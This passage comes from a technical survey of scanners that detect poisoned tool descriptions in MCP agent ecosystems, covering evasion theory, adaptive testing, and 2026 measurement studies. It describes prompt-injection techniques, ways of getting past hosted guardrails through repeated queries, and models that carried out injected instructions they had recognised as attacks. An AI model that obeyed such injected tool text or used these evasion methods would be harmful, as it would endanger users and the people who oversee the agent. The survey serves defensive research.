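*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a wider class of filters, again without requiring the attacker to reconstruct the filter. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved more generally that if a defender can efficiently learn a filter from labelled examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy of it from the filter's verdicts. The attacker can use the same learning method, and has the advantage that a filter of the kind the method produces fits the verdicts exactly.

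The proof assumes plenty of data, and it measures the copy's accuracy on ordinary messages. A copy that agrees with the filter on 99 percent of ordinary mail might still be wrong about a carefully disguised message. The proof also does not directly cover hand-written pattern rules.

### Public rules and free private tests

An attacker who can read a linear filter's scores can calculate a disguise that needs few changes, without sending any of those 261,000 tests. If the filter is a language-model judge, an attacker with a private copy still has to test drafts, but pays for little besides computing.

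But knowing the rules does not reduce what a sender loses by disguising a message. A watch seller who knows every score must still accept a loss of 3 to get under a threshold of 5, and would have to accept a loss of 8 to get under a threshold of 2. If a scanner's rules are public, its strength therefore depends on how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker rewrites it to pass.

Pattern rules often do badly by this measure. The publisher of the kitchen-scale tool could easily reword its instruction to the assistant, but would have to keep the brand name. A rule against brand names would be hard to evade, but it would also flag every legitimate tool that names its manufacturer.

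### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates a filter's strength

Many evaluations collect known attacks, run the filter on them and report the recall. The ordinary filter in the table would have shown 80 percent recall on such a test, even though a sender free to add words could get every message past it.

The problem is worse when a filter's makers test it on the same attacks they used to design it, or on similar ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that existing collections of attacks are small enough for a defence to overfit to them. An overfitted photo classifier may still do fairly well on new pictures that resemble familiar ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for attacks unlike those the defence was built on. Someone who writes a scanner's rules from published examples of tool poisoning and tests them on other published examples runs the same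 risk.

In an adaptive test, the tester revises the attacks in response to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the attack must account for the new version.

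The paper also recommends counting the best attack on each item instead of averaging the attacks. Suppose a tester rewrites ten poisoned descriptions in two styles. The first style gets descriptions 1 to 3 past the scanner, and the second gets descriptions 4 to 6 through. The average success rate is 30 percent, but an attacker who can test both styles privately will use whichever works for each description and succeed with 60 percent.

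Adaptive tests can also be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which were meant to protect classifiers, mainly of images, from inputs altered to cause mistakes. Almost all of the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The problem persists with language models. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences, with success rates above 90 percent against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

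An adaptive test proves that a scanner has a weakness if the testers get past it. If they don't, how convincing the result is depends on how hard they tried, so a report should state what they knew, how many attempts they made and whether they could see the scanner's verdicts. Tests on fixed sets are still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken a rule and for estimating how many careless attackers a scanner will stop.

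### Keeping the rules secret

If publishing the rules helps attackers, defenders can hide them, either by distributing the scanner without revealing its rules or by keeping it on their own servers and returning only verdicts. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, defenders should not rely on this secrecy, but it might still delay attackers enough to be worthwhile.

Hiding a scanner's rules gives little protection if attackers can run the scanner themselves. Antivirus companies do not normally publish all their detection rules, so criminals built services that tested malware against many antivirus products. One of these, Scan4You, opened in 2009 and ran until 2017, when the FBI arrested two main suspects, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*. A later service, AVCheck, became one of the most widely used in the world, according to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection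 tool deactivated*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Criminals could disguise their malware, test it there, and release it once the antivirus products no longer detected it. In May 2025, US prosecutors announced the seizure of four web domains that offered services for evading antivirus software (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*). Prosecutors can make private testing more expensive and risky, but they may not stop a service until it has run for years, as Scan4You did.

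Hosting the scanner, as Snyk does for part of its analysis, prevents attackers from testing against it in private, but they can still learn from its verdicts. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the hidden rules of three commercial AI systems' filters, with a rule-matching rate above 92 percent, for less than $85 in fees. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported getting past two companies' hosted filters after about 660,000 queries for one and 800,000 for the other, though the filters revealed only whether they had flagged a request.

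These queries cost only a few hundred dollars per filter, but developing the attack took months of research. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and noted that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. A registry could do this easily, since an honest publisher has no reason to submit thousands of versions of one description, but a malicious publisher could spread the attempts over several accounts.

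How long the secrecy lasts also depends on how often the rules change. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of a filter would still help a sender after the filter is retrained. Vorobeychik and Li's work suggests that it often would, because two accurate filters must agree on most messages. Unlike changing a cipher's key, which makes the old key useless, replacing one good filter with another may leave many old disguises working.

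Secrecy can also increase the defender's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone with a true credit score of at least 60. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points without becoming more reliable, so the bank sets the threshold at 70. If the rule is public, everyone with a true score from 60 to 69 raises their score to 70 and gets a loan, while nobody below 60 can reach the threshold, so the bank makes no errors. If the rule is secret and applicants guess that the threshold is 65, those from 60 to 64 raise their scores only to 65 and those from 65 to 69 do nothing, so the bank rejects all of these qualified people.

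The same can happen to an honest publisher who would remove a harmless phrase but doesn't know which phrase the scanner flags. But hiding the rules can also make dishonest publishers guess wrong, which is what the defender wants. Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which secrecy reduced the total error, so its effect depends on who submits tools and how well they guess. Their model also assumes that the defender designed the rule to account for people adapting to it, and many pattern rules are not designed that way.

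### Randomising the verdict

A defender can also make the scanner unpredictable, for example by choosing at random between two sets of rules. Yang (2018) reported in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* that adding randomness during training and use made a standard type of classifier more robust on spam and intrusion data.

Vorobeychik and Li calculated how much a defender gains by choosing at random between two filters. An attacker who disguises a message to evade the first filter fails only if the defender uses the second and the two filters disagree about the message. If the defender uses each filter half the time and they disagree on a share Δ of messages, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two filters that are each wrong about 5 percent of messages can disagree on at most 10 percent, so the attack succeeds at least 95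 percent of the time. Filters that disagree more often would lower this figure, but at least one of them would have to be less accurate.

In the model, the best policy against this kind of targeted attack was to choose between the filters with equal probability. Against indiscriminate attacks such as mass spam, the defender usually did better by always using the more accurate filter. A publisher who rewrites one description for one scanner is closer to the targeted case.

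Randomness also helps attackers who keep trying. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that if a random classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. If a scanner has a 90 percent chance of flagging a certain description each time, and the publisher submits the same text 20 times, the chance that the scanner flags it every time is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. A scanner with fixed verdicts would give the same answer all 20 times. A language-model judge whose answers vary between runs has this weakness even if nobody intended it to be random. A registry can prevent simple resubmission by storing its first verdict on each text, but a slightly altered text would get a new chance.

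Lucas and colleagues also made fixed versions of three randomised defences for image classifiers. Two were about as robust as the originals. The third kept about three quarters of its robustness with one fixed noise pattern, and all of it when it alternated between three patterns. So most of the protection came from parts of the design other than the randomness. Fixed verdicts also make evaluation easier, because a tester who finds a failure can reproduce it.

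### Secrecy and outside testing

Outside researchers find it harder to test a secret scanner. The code for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was public or available on request, and they studied it to find likely weaknesses. Without the code, users might have trusted the designers' figures for longer. Nasr and colleagues therefore urge designers to publish their code and make their defences easy for others to attack.

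A company can keep its rules from the public and still let chosen outsiders test them. Britain's AI Security Institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about its attack before publishing, and both companies developed countermeasures. The institute also withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method. This helps attackers less than full publication would. But the company can usually decide who tests its scanner, and the public must trust testers whose work it cannot fully check.

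## Pattern rules tested on poisoned tool descriptions in two 2026 studies

Cisco publishes its pattern rules, so outsiders can measure how well they work. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested them in September on servers they had altered to be malicious. In November, Shaikh and Montaruli reported results for three simpler checks they had written. In both studies the rules missed more than half of the attacks, although nobody had tuned those attacks to get past them.

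### Cisco's rules on altered servers

King and colleagues recorded 4,047 agent sessions to find out what kind of evidence best reveals an attack on an agent. They call the collection ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence). In each session, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on one request in a fresh container, an isolated environment on the computer. The researchers saved the manifest, the agent's transcript and a log of system calls, which are requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another computer.

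About half of the sessions used 31 real MCP servers by other developers, with source code edited by hand to imitate a compromised package. The remaining 2,068 sessions covered attacks that arrive by other routes, such as a file or a web page, and had no MCP server for a scanner to inspect.

They then ran version 4.8.1 of Cisco's MCP Scanner on the saved manifests, using all ten of its bundled YARA rule sets. A session counted as flagged if any rule fired. The rules flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, or 15.9 percent. They also flagged about 186 of the 1,140 other sessions, or 16.3 percent.

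Attacks took effect in 39 percent of all 1,871 sessions and in 38 percent of the flagged ones, so choosing sessions at random would have identified successful attacks as well as the flags did.

The 1,140 other sessions include some in which the server was malicious but the agent never used the altered tool, and a few in which the agent used it but the attack was of a kind that leaves no trace in the recordings. If a rule correctly flagged a poisoned description that the agent ignored, the study counted a false positive. In ACE as a whole, 1,068 of the 2,293 sessions counted as negative (47 percent) contained an attack like this. The scanner results do not separate them from the sessions with non-malicious servers.

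The false-positive rate for honest servers could therefore be lower than 16.3 percent, but only if the rules flagged these unsuccessful attacks more often than the successful ones. If they flagged both at 15.9 percent, the rate for honest servers would be slightly above 16.3 percent. The rules may have flagged the unsuccessful attacks more often, for example if wording blatant enough to trigger a rule also deterred the agent from using the tool, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether this happened.

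Both percentages also count sessions, not servers. A pattern rule always produces the same result on the same manifest, so a benign server whose description happens to match a rule adds a false positive in every session where it appears. With only 31 servers, a few such descriptions could account for much of the 16.3 percent. Some of the 116 correct flags may be accidental for the same reason. If a rule flags a server's original description, it will still flag it after someone makes the code malicious, and that flag will count as a detection.

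King and colleagues tested only part of Cisco's product. They left out the language-model judge and the AI Defense service, and they gave the scanner only manifests, so it could not use its separate mode for source code. According to Cisco, that mode follows data through a server's files and uses a language model to check whether the code does what its documentation claims. Cisco recommends it when customers can get the source code, and the other engines when they can't. The researchers had the source code for the servers in ACE, since they had edited it. The 15.9 percent is a result for the rules alone, and the full product might have done much better.

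### Why so many attacks passed

King and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the rules match particular phrases. Cisco's rule against coercive descriptions, for example, matches only a short list of expressions. The altered servers gave the agent the same kinds of orders but worded them differently, such as a compliance requirement or advice on getting complete results. The researchers think Cisco's rules encode the examples in published papers on tool poisoning and do not detect the type of attack.

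More or better phrases could reduce this problem, but they could not detect alterations that leave the manifest unchanged. Of the 82 different malicious alterations, 52 changed only what the server did. Some of these servers secretly logged the user's requests or read login keys while doing their normal work. Others put instructions to the agent in a tool's results, which a manifest scan does not cover. Even a perfect manifest scanner could have found evidence of at most 30 of the 82 alterations, or 37 percent.

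For those 52 alterations, the honest and malicious servers give the scanner identical text, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem assumes. So it is unsurprising that the overall recall and false-positive rate were almost equal.

Scanners that read code can find some attacks that don't show up in a manifest. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers in 2025, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and tried two scanners on them. Invariant's MCP-Scan, which was mainly looking for poisoned tool descriptions, flagged four of the ten servers that had them and none of the other 110. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had a language model, GPT-4o, read each server's code and configuration. It identified all ten servers with malicious startup code, but it too caught only four of the ten with poisoned descriptions. A newer model might do better. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

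Another approach is to replace hand-written rules with a classifier trained on examples. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that BERT, a small language model, and a support vector classifier, a standard statistical method, both outperformed YARA rules on malicious tool descriptions. The study found no single feature that marks a description as malicious and concluded that whether a description is malicious depends on its overall context, which fits King and colleagues' finding about paraphrases.

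It also calls YARA rules largely obsolete, which is an overstatement, since rules still take little compute to run and are easy to inspect. A classifier that reads only descriptions would also have missed the 52 alterations that left the manifest unchanged.

### Detectors that watch the agent at work

King and colleagues compared Cisco's rules with four detectors that examine a session after it has finished. XGBoost and TabPFN are statistical classifiers that use counts, such as how many files the agent's programs opened. Qwen3-80B is a general language model used as a judge, and Llama-3.1-8B is a smaller language model that the researchers trained for the task. They also tested the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source program that applies rules to system calls.

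| Detector | Evidence it reads | Successful attacks flagged | Other sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's pattern rules | Manifest | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | Manifest, transcript and system calls | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| TabPFN | Manifest, transcript and system calls | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| XGBoost | Manifest, transcript and system calls | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% |
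| Falco's default rules | System calls | 100% | 100% |

Falco has the highest recall in the table, but at least one of its rules fired in every session, so an alert does not distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones. Its default rules suit a server that does the same job for months, where programs rarely open a command line, read a file that might hold credentials or create a hidden temporary file. The agent's software does all three in ordinary work. The rule about command lines, for example, fired in 99.3 percent of harmless sessions and 99.2 percent of malicious ones. Counting how many rules fired in each session helped very little.

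The four other detectors had an advantage over Cisco's rules. Three of them trained on other ACE sessions that contained the same kinds of attack, and Qwen received 14 labelled examples. Performance fell when the researchers tested on a whole family of attacks withheld from the training data. XGBoost scored a successful attack above another session 98.8 percent of the time when it had trained on every kind of attack, but only 85.0 percent of the time with unfamiliar families. For Llama, the figure fell from 97.7 to 92.2 percent.

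Some of Llama's success may also have come from details specific to the laboratory. For safety, the simulated attacks sent data to network addresses that real services do not use. When King and colleagues masked the outside addresses and the names of temporary files in both training and testing, Llama's result for unfamiliar families fell from 92.2 to 75.9 percent. Masking also removed information that a detector could legitimately use, so not all of the drop is due to those laboratory details.

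Even so, the detectors caught most of the 615 successful attacks that Cisco's rules missed. Qwen caught 460 and Llama caught 602. Adding the rules to Llama would have caught one more attack and added up to 186 flags on other sessions. The rules have one advantage in that they run before the agent has used the server. These detectors judge a finished session, which is too late to prevent the theft of a key.

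### Three simple checks

Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 attack scenarios are part of mcpvenom, a program they released for testing agents. They added a scanner that reads each tool description when the agent first receives the manifest. The scanner runs three checks, none of which needs a language model. The first looks for instructions, such as a command followed by a tool name or web address. The second looks for encoded text, and the third flags any description longer than 500 characters.

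The scenarios contained 95 descriptions in all, and the scanner rejected a scenario if it flagged any of that scenario's descriptions. For comparison, the researchers took 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, including GitHub's own and a popular browser-control server.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Harmless descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 20 (44.4%) | 6 (4.8%) |
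| Encoded text | 0 | 1 (0.8%) |
| Length | 2 (4.4%) | 3 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The check for instructions found every poisoned scenario that the scanner caught. The encoding check caught nothing, because the scenarios with encoded text used an encoding it does not recognise. The two scenarios with long descriptions also contained instructions that the scanner had already found. Dropping the encoding and length checks would have left recall unchanged and cut the false alarms from nine to six.

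In some of the 25 scenarios that passed, the attacker put the instructions outside the description, for example in a tool's results. In others, the attacker phrased the instruction as a policy statement, wrote it in another language, built it around a file path or hid it in invisible characters.

The scenarios that the scanner missed differed widely in how often they succeeded, which a simple count does not show. Invisible characters never worked in 209 runs, so missing them did no harm in this test. Instructions in another language succeeded in 66 percent of runs, and the single scenario of parameter binding, which concerns the arguments of a tool call, succeeded in 51.9 percent. The average for all scenarios was 22.9 percent. An attacker therefore does not have to weaken a description to get it past these checks, because some of the wordings they miss are among the most effective.

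Six of the nine false alarms occurred because the description named another tool on the same server, typically to tell the agent which of two similar tools to use. Descriptions should distinguish a tool for text files from one for images, for example, because otherwise the agent may choose the wrong one. But poisoned descriptions also name other tools, as when Invariant's malicious server gave Cursor a false rule about sending email. A rule that ignored all mentions of other tools would remove these six false alarms but miss many attacks. A narrower exception might cover only tools on the same server, since a publisher who controls both tools gains less by redirecting the agent between them. A scanner could apply this exception if it had data on which server each tool came from, but nobody has published a test of it.

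Shaikh and Montaruli wrote the checks themselves and already knew the scenarios, which probably helped the scanner if it affected the result at all. The 125 harmless descriptions are also a small sample, so nine flags would not be very surprising even if the true false-positive rate were 4 percent or 12 percent.

### From one description to a whole server

A false-positive rate of 7.2 percent per description sounds tolerable, but users install servers, not single descriptions. The ten servers in the sample had 12 or 13 tools each on average. Suppose that a scanner rejects a server if it flags any of its tools, and that each harmless description independently has a 7.2 percent chance of a flag. The chance that all the descriptions on a harmless server with 12 tools pass is

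0.928^12 ≈ 0.41

so the scanner rejects the server about 59 percent of the time. With only the check for instructions, which flags 4.8 percent of harmless descriptions, the figure is about 45 percent.

Now suppose that a malicious server has one poisoned tool and 11 harmless ones, and that the scanner catches the poisoned tool 44.4 percent of the time. The whole server passes only if the scanner misses the poisoned tool and also passes the other 11:

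0.556 × 0.928^11 ≈ 0.24

The scanner rejects this server about 76 percent of the time, but most of the increase from 44 percent comes from false alarms about the harmless tools. A flag is about six times as likely for a poisoned description as for a harmless one, but only 1.3 times as likely for a malicious server of this size as for a harmless one.

The flags are probably not independent. One developer often writes all the descriptions on a server, and a developer who mentions a sibling tool in one description may do so in several. The scanner would have rejected one of the ten servers if all nine false alarms had come from the same server, and nine if each had come from a different one. The calculation gives about six, and clustering would reduce that number.

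The false-positive rates in the two studies are not comparable because King and colleagues counted a session as flagged if any rule fired anywhere in the manifest. By the same arithmetic, if their servers also had 12 tools each and the flags were independent, a rate of 16.3 percent per manifest would correspond to only about 1.5 percent per description. Cisco's rules may therefore flag descriptions much less often than Shaikh and Montaruli's checks do, which would help explain the lower recall of Cisco's rules.

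A scanner can avoid part of this problem by naming the tool it flagged, as Cisco's does, so that a person can read one description instead of rejecting twelve. Someone still has to read it, and how often that is worth the effort depends on how common malicious tools are.

### Attackers who had not tried to pass

Neither study tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker runs a draft through the scanner, sees which rule fired and revises the draft. King and colleagues wrote their alterations to imitate compromised packages. Shaikh and Montaruli adapted theirs mainly from published techniques and used the same ones against every model. The recall figures of 15.9 and 44.4 percent therefore apply to attackers who ignore the scanner.

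If the attackers behind the 116 flagged sessions in ACE had instead checked their manifests against Cisco's rules first and reworded whatever triggered one, the rules would have caught none of the 731 successful attacks. They would still have flagged up to 186 other sessions, in which no attack had succeeded. Some of the 116 flags may have come from the original developers' wording, but attackers could change that text too.

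If a scanner catches only 16 percent of attacks that were not tuned to evade it, a pass is weak evidence that a description is safe, even before anyone tries a cleverer attack. The false alarms also matter, because honest publishers do not normally test their descriptions against a scanner.

### Who should check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The reports covered related problems, including unvalidated inputs and tools that change after approval, so not all the replies directly address a proposal for scanning. But they show who each organisation thinks is responsible.

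- The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that protection against tools that change comes from "host-side review of tool calls", which leaves the job to the application.
- LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the agent frameworks in the study, said that its library should pass on information exactly as it receives it. It added: "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation." It closed a second report, about inputs that bypassed a check of their format, on the ground that the software was working as intended.
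- Microsoft, replying about its AutoGen framework, said that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, called the behaviour a matter of trusted configuration. It expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service, and promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

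Each position is reasonable for software that connects a company's agent to the company's own server. A library that silently altered or dropped descriptions would be hard to build on, and an application knows more than a library about what its user wants. The positions are weaker for servers that users find in public catalogues. Reviewing tool calls comes too late to keep a poisoned description out of the model's context. Telling users to vet servers assumes that they can, but most will never see the descriptions, and reading them would not have exposed the 52 alterations in ACE that left the manifest unchanged.

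Shaikh and Montaruli argue that technical difficulty is not what stops frameworks from scanning, since the checks take little compute and run at most once per session. Their results suggest a practical obstacle, though. A framework that rejected every server with a flagged description would turn away many legitimate servers and still admit more than half of the attack scenarios. Warnings would do less damage, but users who see them every day for legitimate servers will learn to ignore them.

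A framework can also reduce attacks without evaluating tool descriptions. Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. Attacks succeeded in 16.6 percent of its runs, compared with 23 to 26 percent for most of the other frameworks. The rule was not designed as a defence against poisoned descriptions. An attacker can avoid it by choosing a new name, but this makes an attack that depends on being mistaken for another tool less effective.

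The choice of model still mattered far more than the scanner, with attack success rates ranging from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro. If the scanner stopped 44.4 percent of attacks and those it missed were as effective as the rest, about 28 percent of all attacks would still succeed against Nova Pro, many times the rate for Fable 5 without a scanner.

Those rates could change with attacks designed for a particular model. The scenarios came mainly from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli caution that a low rate may partly reflect a model having seen similar ones in training. A model can also recognise an attack and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the attacker's instructions in only 10 runs, but in 4 of them it identified the text as an attack before making the harmful call. Newer models do not always resist better. The rate fell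 from 14.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9 percent for Sonnet 5, but doubled from 21.6 percent for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7 percent for Mistral Large 3.

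## Scans of whole registries and the problem of false alarms

A false alarm about one server wastes a few minutes of a user's time, but a registry that scans every server it lists can produce thousands of false alarms. Since 2025, several research groups have scanned large parts of the public MCP ecosystem, and a few have checked by hand how many of the flags were correct.

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, studied existing scanners using MCPZoo, their collection of 64,611 different servers. The scanners flagged 96.89 percent of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results were also clearly inconsistent with one another.

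A flag that applies to 97 percent of servers is weak evidence that any one of them is dangerous. If 1 percent of servers are dangerous and the scanners flag all of those, a flagged server has a 1.03 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 percent before the scan. A pass would be more informative, but only 3 percent of servers get one.

The figure for alerts does not apply directly to servers, because one server can have many alerts. If each alert independently had a 50 percent chance of being true, a server with five alerts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one real problem. Most servers could therefore have some weakness even though most alerts are false.

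Building the collection was difficult because much published code needs repairs before it will start, and a scanner that needs a live manifest cannot inspect a server that won't start. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent read each server's code, wrote the configuration to run it in a container, and revised the configuration after each failed attempt. A server counted as runnable only if it also answered basic requests, such as one for its list of tools. In December 2025, 29 percent of the distinct servers met this standard, and by July 2026 about 58 percent did.

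### Which flags turn out to be right

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured precision separately for each kind of weakness. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry and applied 31 patterns in eight classes, which produced 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers. One person then judged 42 findings from each of seven classes. The last column below gives the number of flagged servers multiplied by the precision.

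| What the flag reports | Right, of 42 | Precision | Servers flagged | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on other software without fixing its version | 39 | 0.93 | 425 | 395 |
| Forwards the caller's credential to another service (token passthrough) | 33 | 0.79 | 98 | 77 |
| Accepts network requests without checking who sent them | 30 | 0.71 | 1,373 | 981 |
| Fetches any web address it receives | 30 | 0.71 | 191 | 136 |
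| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 16 | 0.38 | 99 | 38 |
| Takes broader permissions than it needs | 10 | 0.24 | 127 | 30 |
| Lets outside text run as a command (command injection) | 7 | 0.17 | 152 | 25 |

A rule can check for a missing version number by reading one line, and the rest of the program is unlikely to change the answer. Command injection depends on how text moves through the program. Suppose the bakery's invoice tool runs a command to print a file. If the tool always generates the file name itself, the command is harmless. If the name comes from a customer's email and the tool doesn't check it, the customer may be able to run commands on the baker's computer. The line that runs the print command can be the same in both cases, so a rule that reads only that line flags both.

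With only 42 judgements per class, precision could be anywhere from 8 to 31 percent for command injection and from 81 to 98 percent for missing versions. These ranges are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. But the person judging the findings counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which probably lowered precision most for classes where the answer depends on code elsewhere.

Scanners do better when they use some of that other code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) combined a general code scanner with a program that links each suspected flaw to the tool whose code contains it. Li and Gao checked 41 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37 (90 percent), counting a flaw as real if one of the tool's arguments reached a dangerous operation unchecked. Their standard and mix of flaws differed from Kraishan's, so the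 gap between their 90 percent and Kraishan's 17 percent does not measure the benefit of the extra step alone. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) goes further by tracing data through the code and then testing the suspected flaw on a running server. It raised no false alarms on its set of benign servers and missed 7.7 percent of the vulnerable ones.

The scanner may have missed more problems than it found. In Kraishan's check for missed problems, the same person examined 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and found real problems in two, or 1.7 percent. The scanner read 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, about 4,000 unflagged files contained a problem. By comparison, about 3,200 of the scanner's 4,719 findings were real, assuming the findings had the same mix of classes as the flagged servers. The estimate of missed files is very rough because it is based on only two cases, and the true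 number could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,000.

The best hand check of tool descriptions is much smaller. Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran Cisco's pattern rules on 433 tools from 33 servers and reviewed all 27 flags. Six pointed to genuine concerns. Ordinary directions, such as to call one tool before another, triggered all eight flags for planted instructions. Another rule reported a possible script attack because a browser tool's description mentioned scripts, which the tool removes from web pages.

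Cankurt gives a "false positive rate" of 78 percent, but this is the share of flags that were wrong, which means the precision was 22 percent. The false-positive rate in the usual sense, the share of harmless tools that were flagged, was no more than about 5 percent, because the scanner flagged at most 21 of more than 400 harmless tools.

Text that describes an attack causes similar errors. Security tools contain examples of the attacks they need to recognise. SpiderRating (2026), which makes a scanner, reported that 55.5 percent of its findings on security-themed servers were false, compared with 27.0 percent on other servers. *VIPER-MCP* found that Cisco's language-model judge made a related mistake, labelling legitimately powerful tools unsafe because it assessed their descriptions without the code.

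### Vulnerable servers and malicious ones

A vulnerable server contains a mistake that someone else could exploit, while a malicious server harms the user because its publisher wants it to. Scanner reports often give both the same label, such as "risky". Li and Gao counted them separately in mid-2025 and found 833 vulnerable servers but only 18 with suspicious descriptions.

One of the vulnerable servers, which drew charts, ran one of its arguments as code without checking it. The developer could fix this after a warning. The 18 suspicious descriptions matched lists of phrases that tell a model to ignore earlier instructions, or of labels meant to attract its attention. Li and Gao read them and found that most were demonstrations of attacks, including a deliberately insecure server for teaching. Five others came from developers who had directed the agent to other tools without realising that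 it might call the wrong one. In one case, the description of a tool for listing emails told the agent to use a second tool afterwards to clear handled messages from the inbox. Li and Gao describe no attack on real users among the 18.

Cankurt's six genuine concerns were also not evidence of malice. They were about capabilities, including a file-search tool's ability to find login keys and a database tool's ability to run arbitrary commands. The audit therefore confirmed none of the 27 flags as evidence of a malicious publisher.

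Public rules also affect the two kinds of problem differently. Publishing a rule about vulnerabilities can reduce their number, because honest developers can run the scanner before publishing and fix what it finds. But a malicious publisher can use the same rule to find wording that passes. The distinction is imperfect, because a malicious publisher could also leave a vulnerability in the code on purpose, and it would look like an honest mistake. Li and Gao also note that an attacker can use one server's description to make the agent send harmful input to someone else's vulnerable server.

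### Finding nothing and not looking

The scanner found no cases of tool poisoning, the eighth class in Kraishan's study, on 14,353 servers, so this class has no precision figure. From this result, Kraishan calculated with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.027 percent of servers had poisoning of the kind the scanner's patterns detect. Kraishan notes that disguised instructions could have escaped those patterns.

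That limit is probably too low. The scanner applied its poisoning patterns to tool definitions recovered from source code, but it recovered these from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories, so it had no descriptions to check in the other 8,813. If only the 4,238 repositories count, the same formula gives an upper limit of 0.09 percent, about three times as high. Kraishan excluded servers from the total when their code was unavailable instead of assuming they were clean, and it would make sense to do the same for repositories with no recovered descriptions.

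Other studies report very different rates. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used a program that interacts with live servers on the internet and reported tool poisoning on 47 of 414. Hasan and colleagues (2025) reported a rate of about 5 percent. Cankurt cites this as a result for 1,899 servers, but *AgentBound* (2025) notes that the scanner that produced it ran on only 73.

| Where the researchers looked | Servers examined | Servers flagged for suspicious or poisoned descriptions | Share |
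|---|---|---|---|
| Source code from the official registry | 14,353 | 0 | 0% |
| Source code from four other catalogues | 31,058 | 18 | 0.06% |
| Open-source servers given to one scanner | 73 | about 4 | about 5% |
| Live servers on the internet | 414 | 47 | 11.4% |

Servers on the open internet may really be worse than those in the official registry, but Kraishan warns that differences between published rates may come from the detectors as much as from the servers. A detector that wrongly flagged 11 percent of harmless servers would report nearly 47 cases among 414 even if none was poisoned.

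When a report gives only the number of flagged servers, readers can mistake servers without results for safe ones. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) started from a catalogue of 21,097 servers. Its static analysis returned results for 4,292 of them and flagged 2,818 for potential vulnerabilities. The flagged servers are 13.4 percent of the catalogue but 66 percent of those with results. Only 1,474 servers, or 7 percent of the catalogue, were analysed and not flagged. The remaining 80 percent had no result.

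Which servers are missing depends partly on their programming language. In the same study, 86.3 percent of local servers written in Python started, but only 11.9 percent of those written in Rust did. A survey that depends on running servers will therefore cover Python servers much better than Rust servers. An attacker who knows this could choose a language or a form of hosting that the scanner handles badly, without disguising any text.

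A registry can record missing and stale scan results separately from clean ones so that they don't look like passes. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a dataset of scans of agent skills, does this for VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Of its 67,453 entries, it lists 233 VirusTotal results as stale and 1,580 as missing.

### The chance that a flag is right

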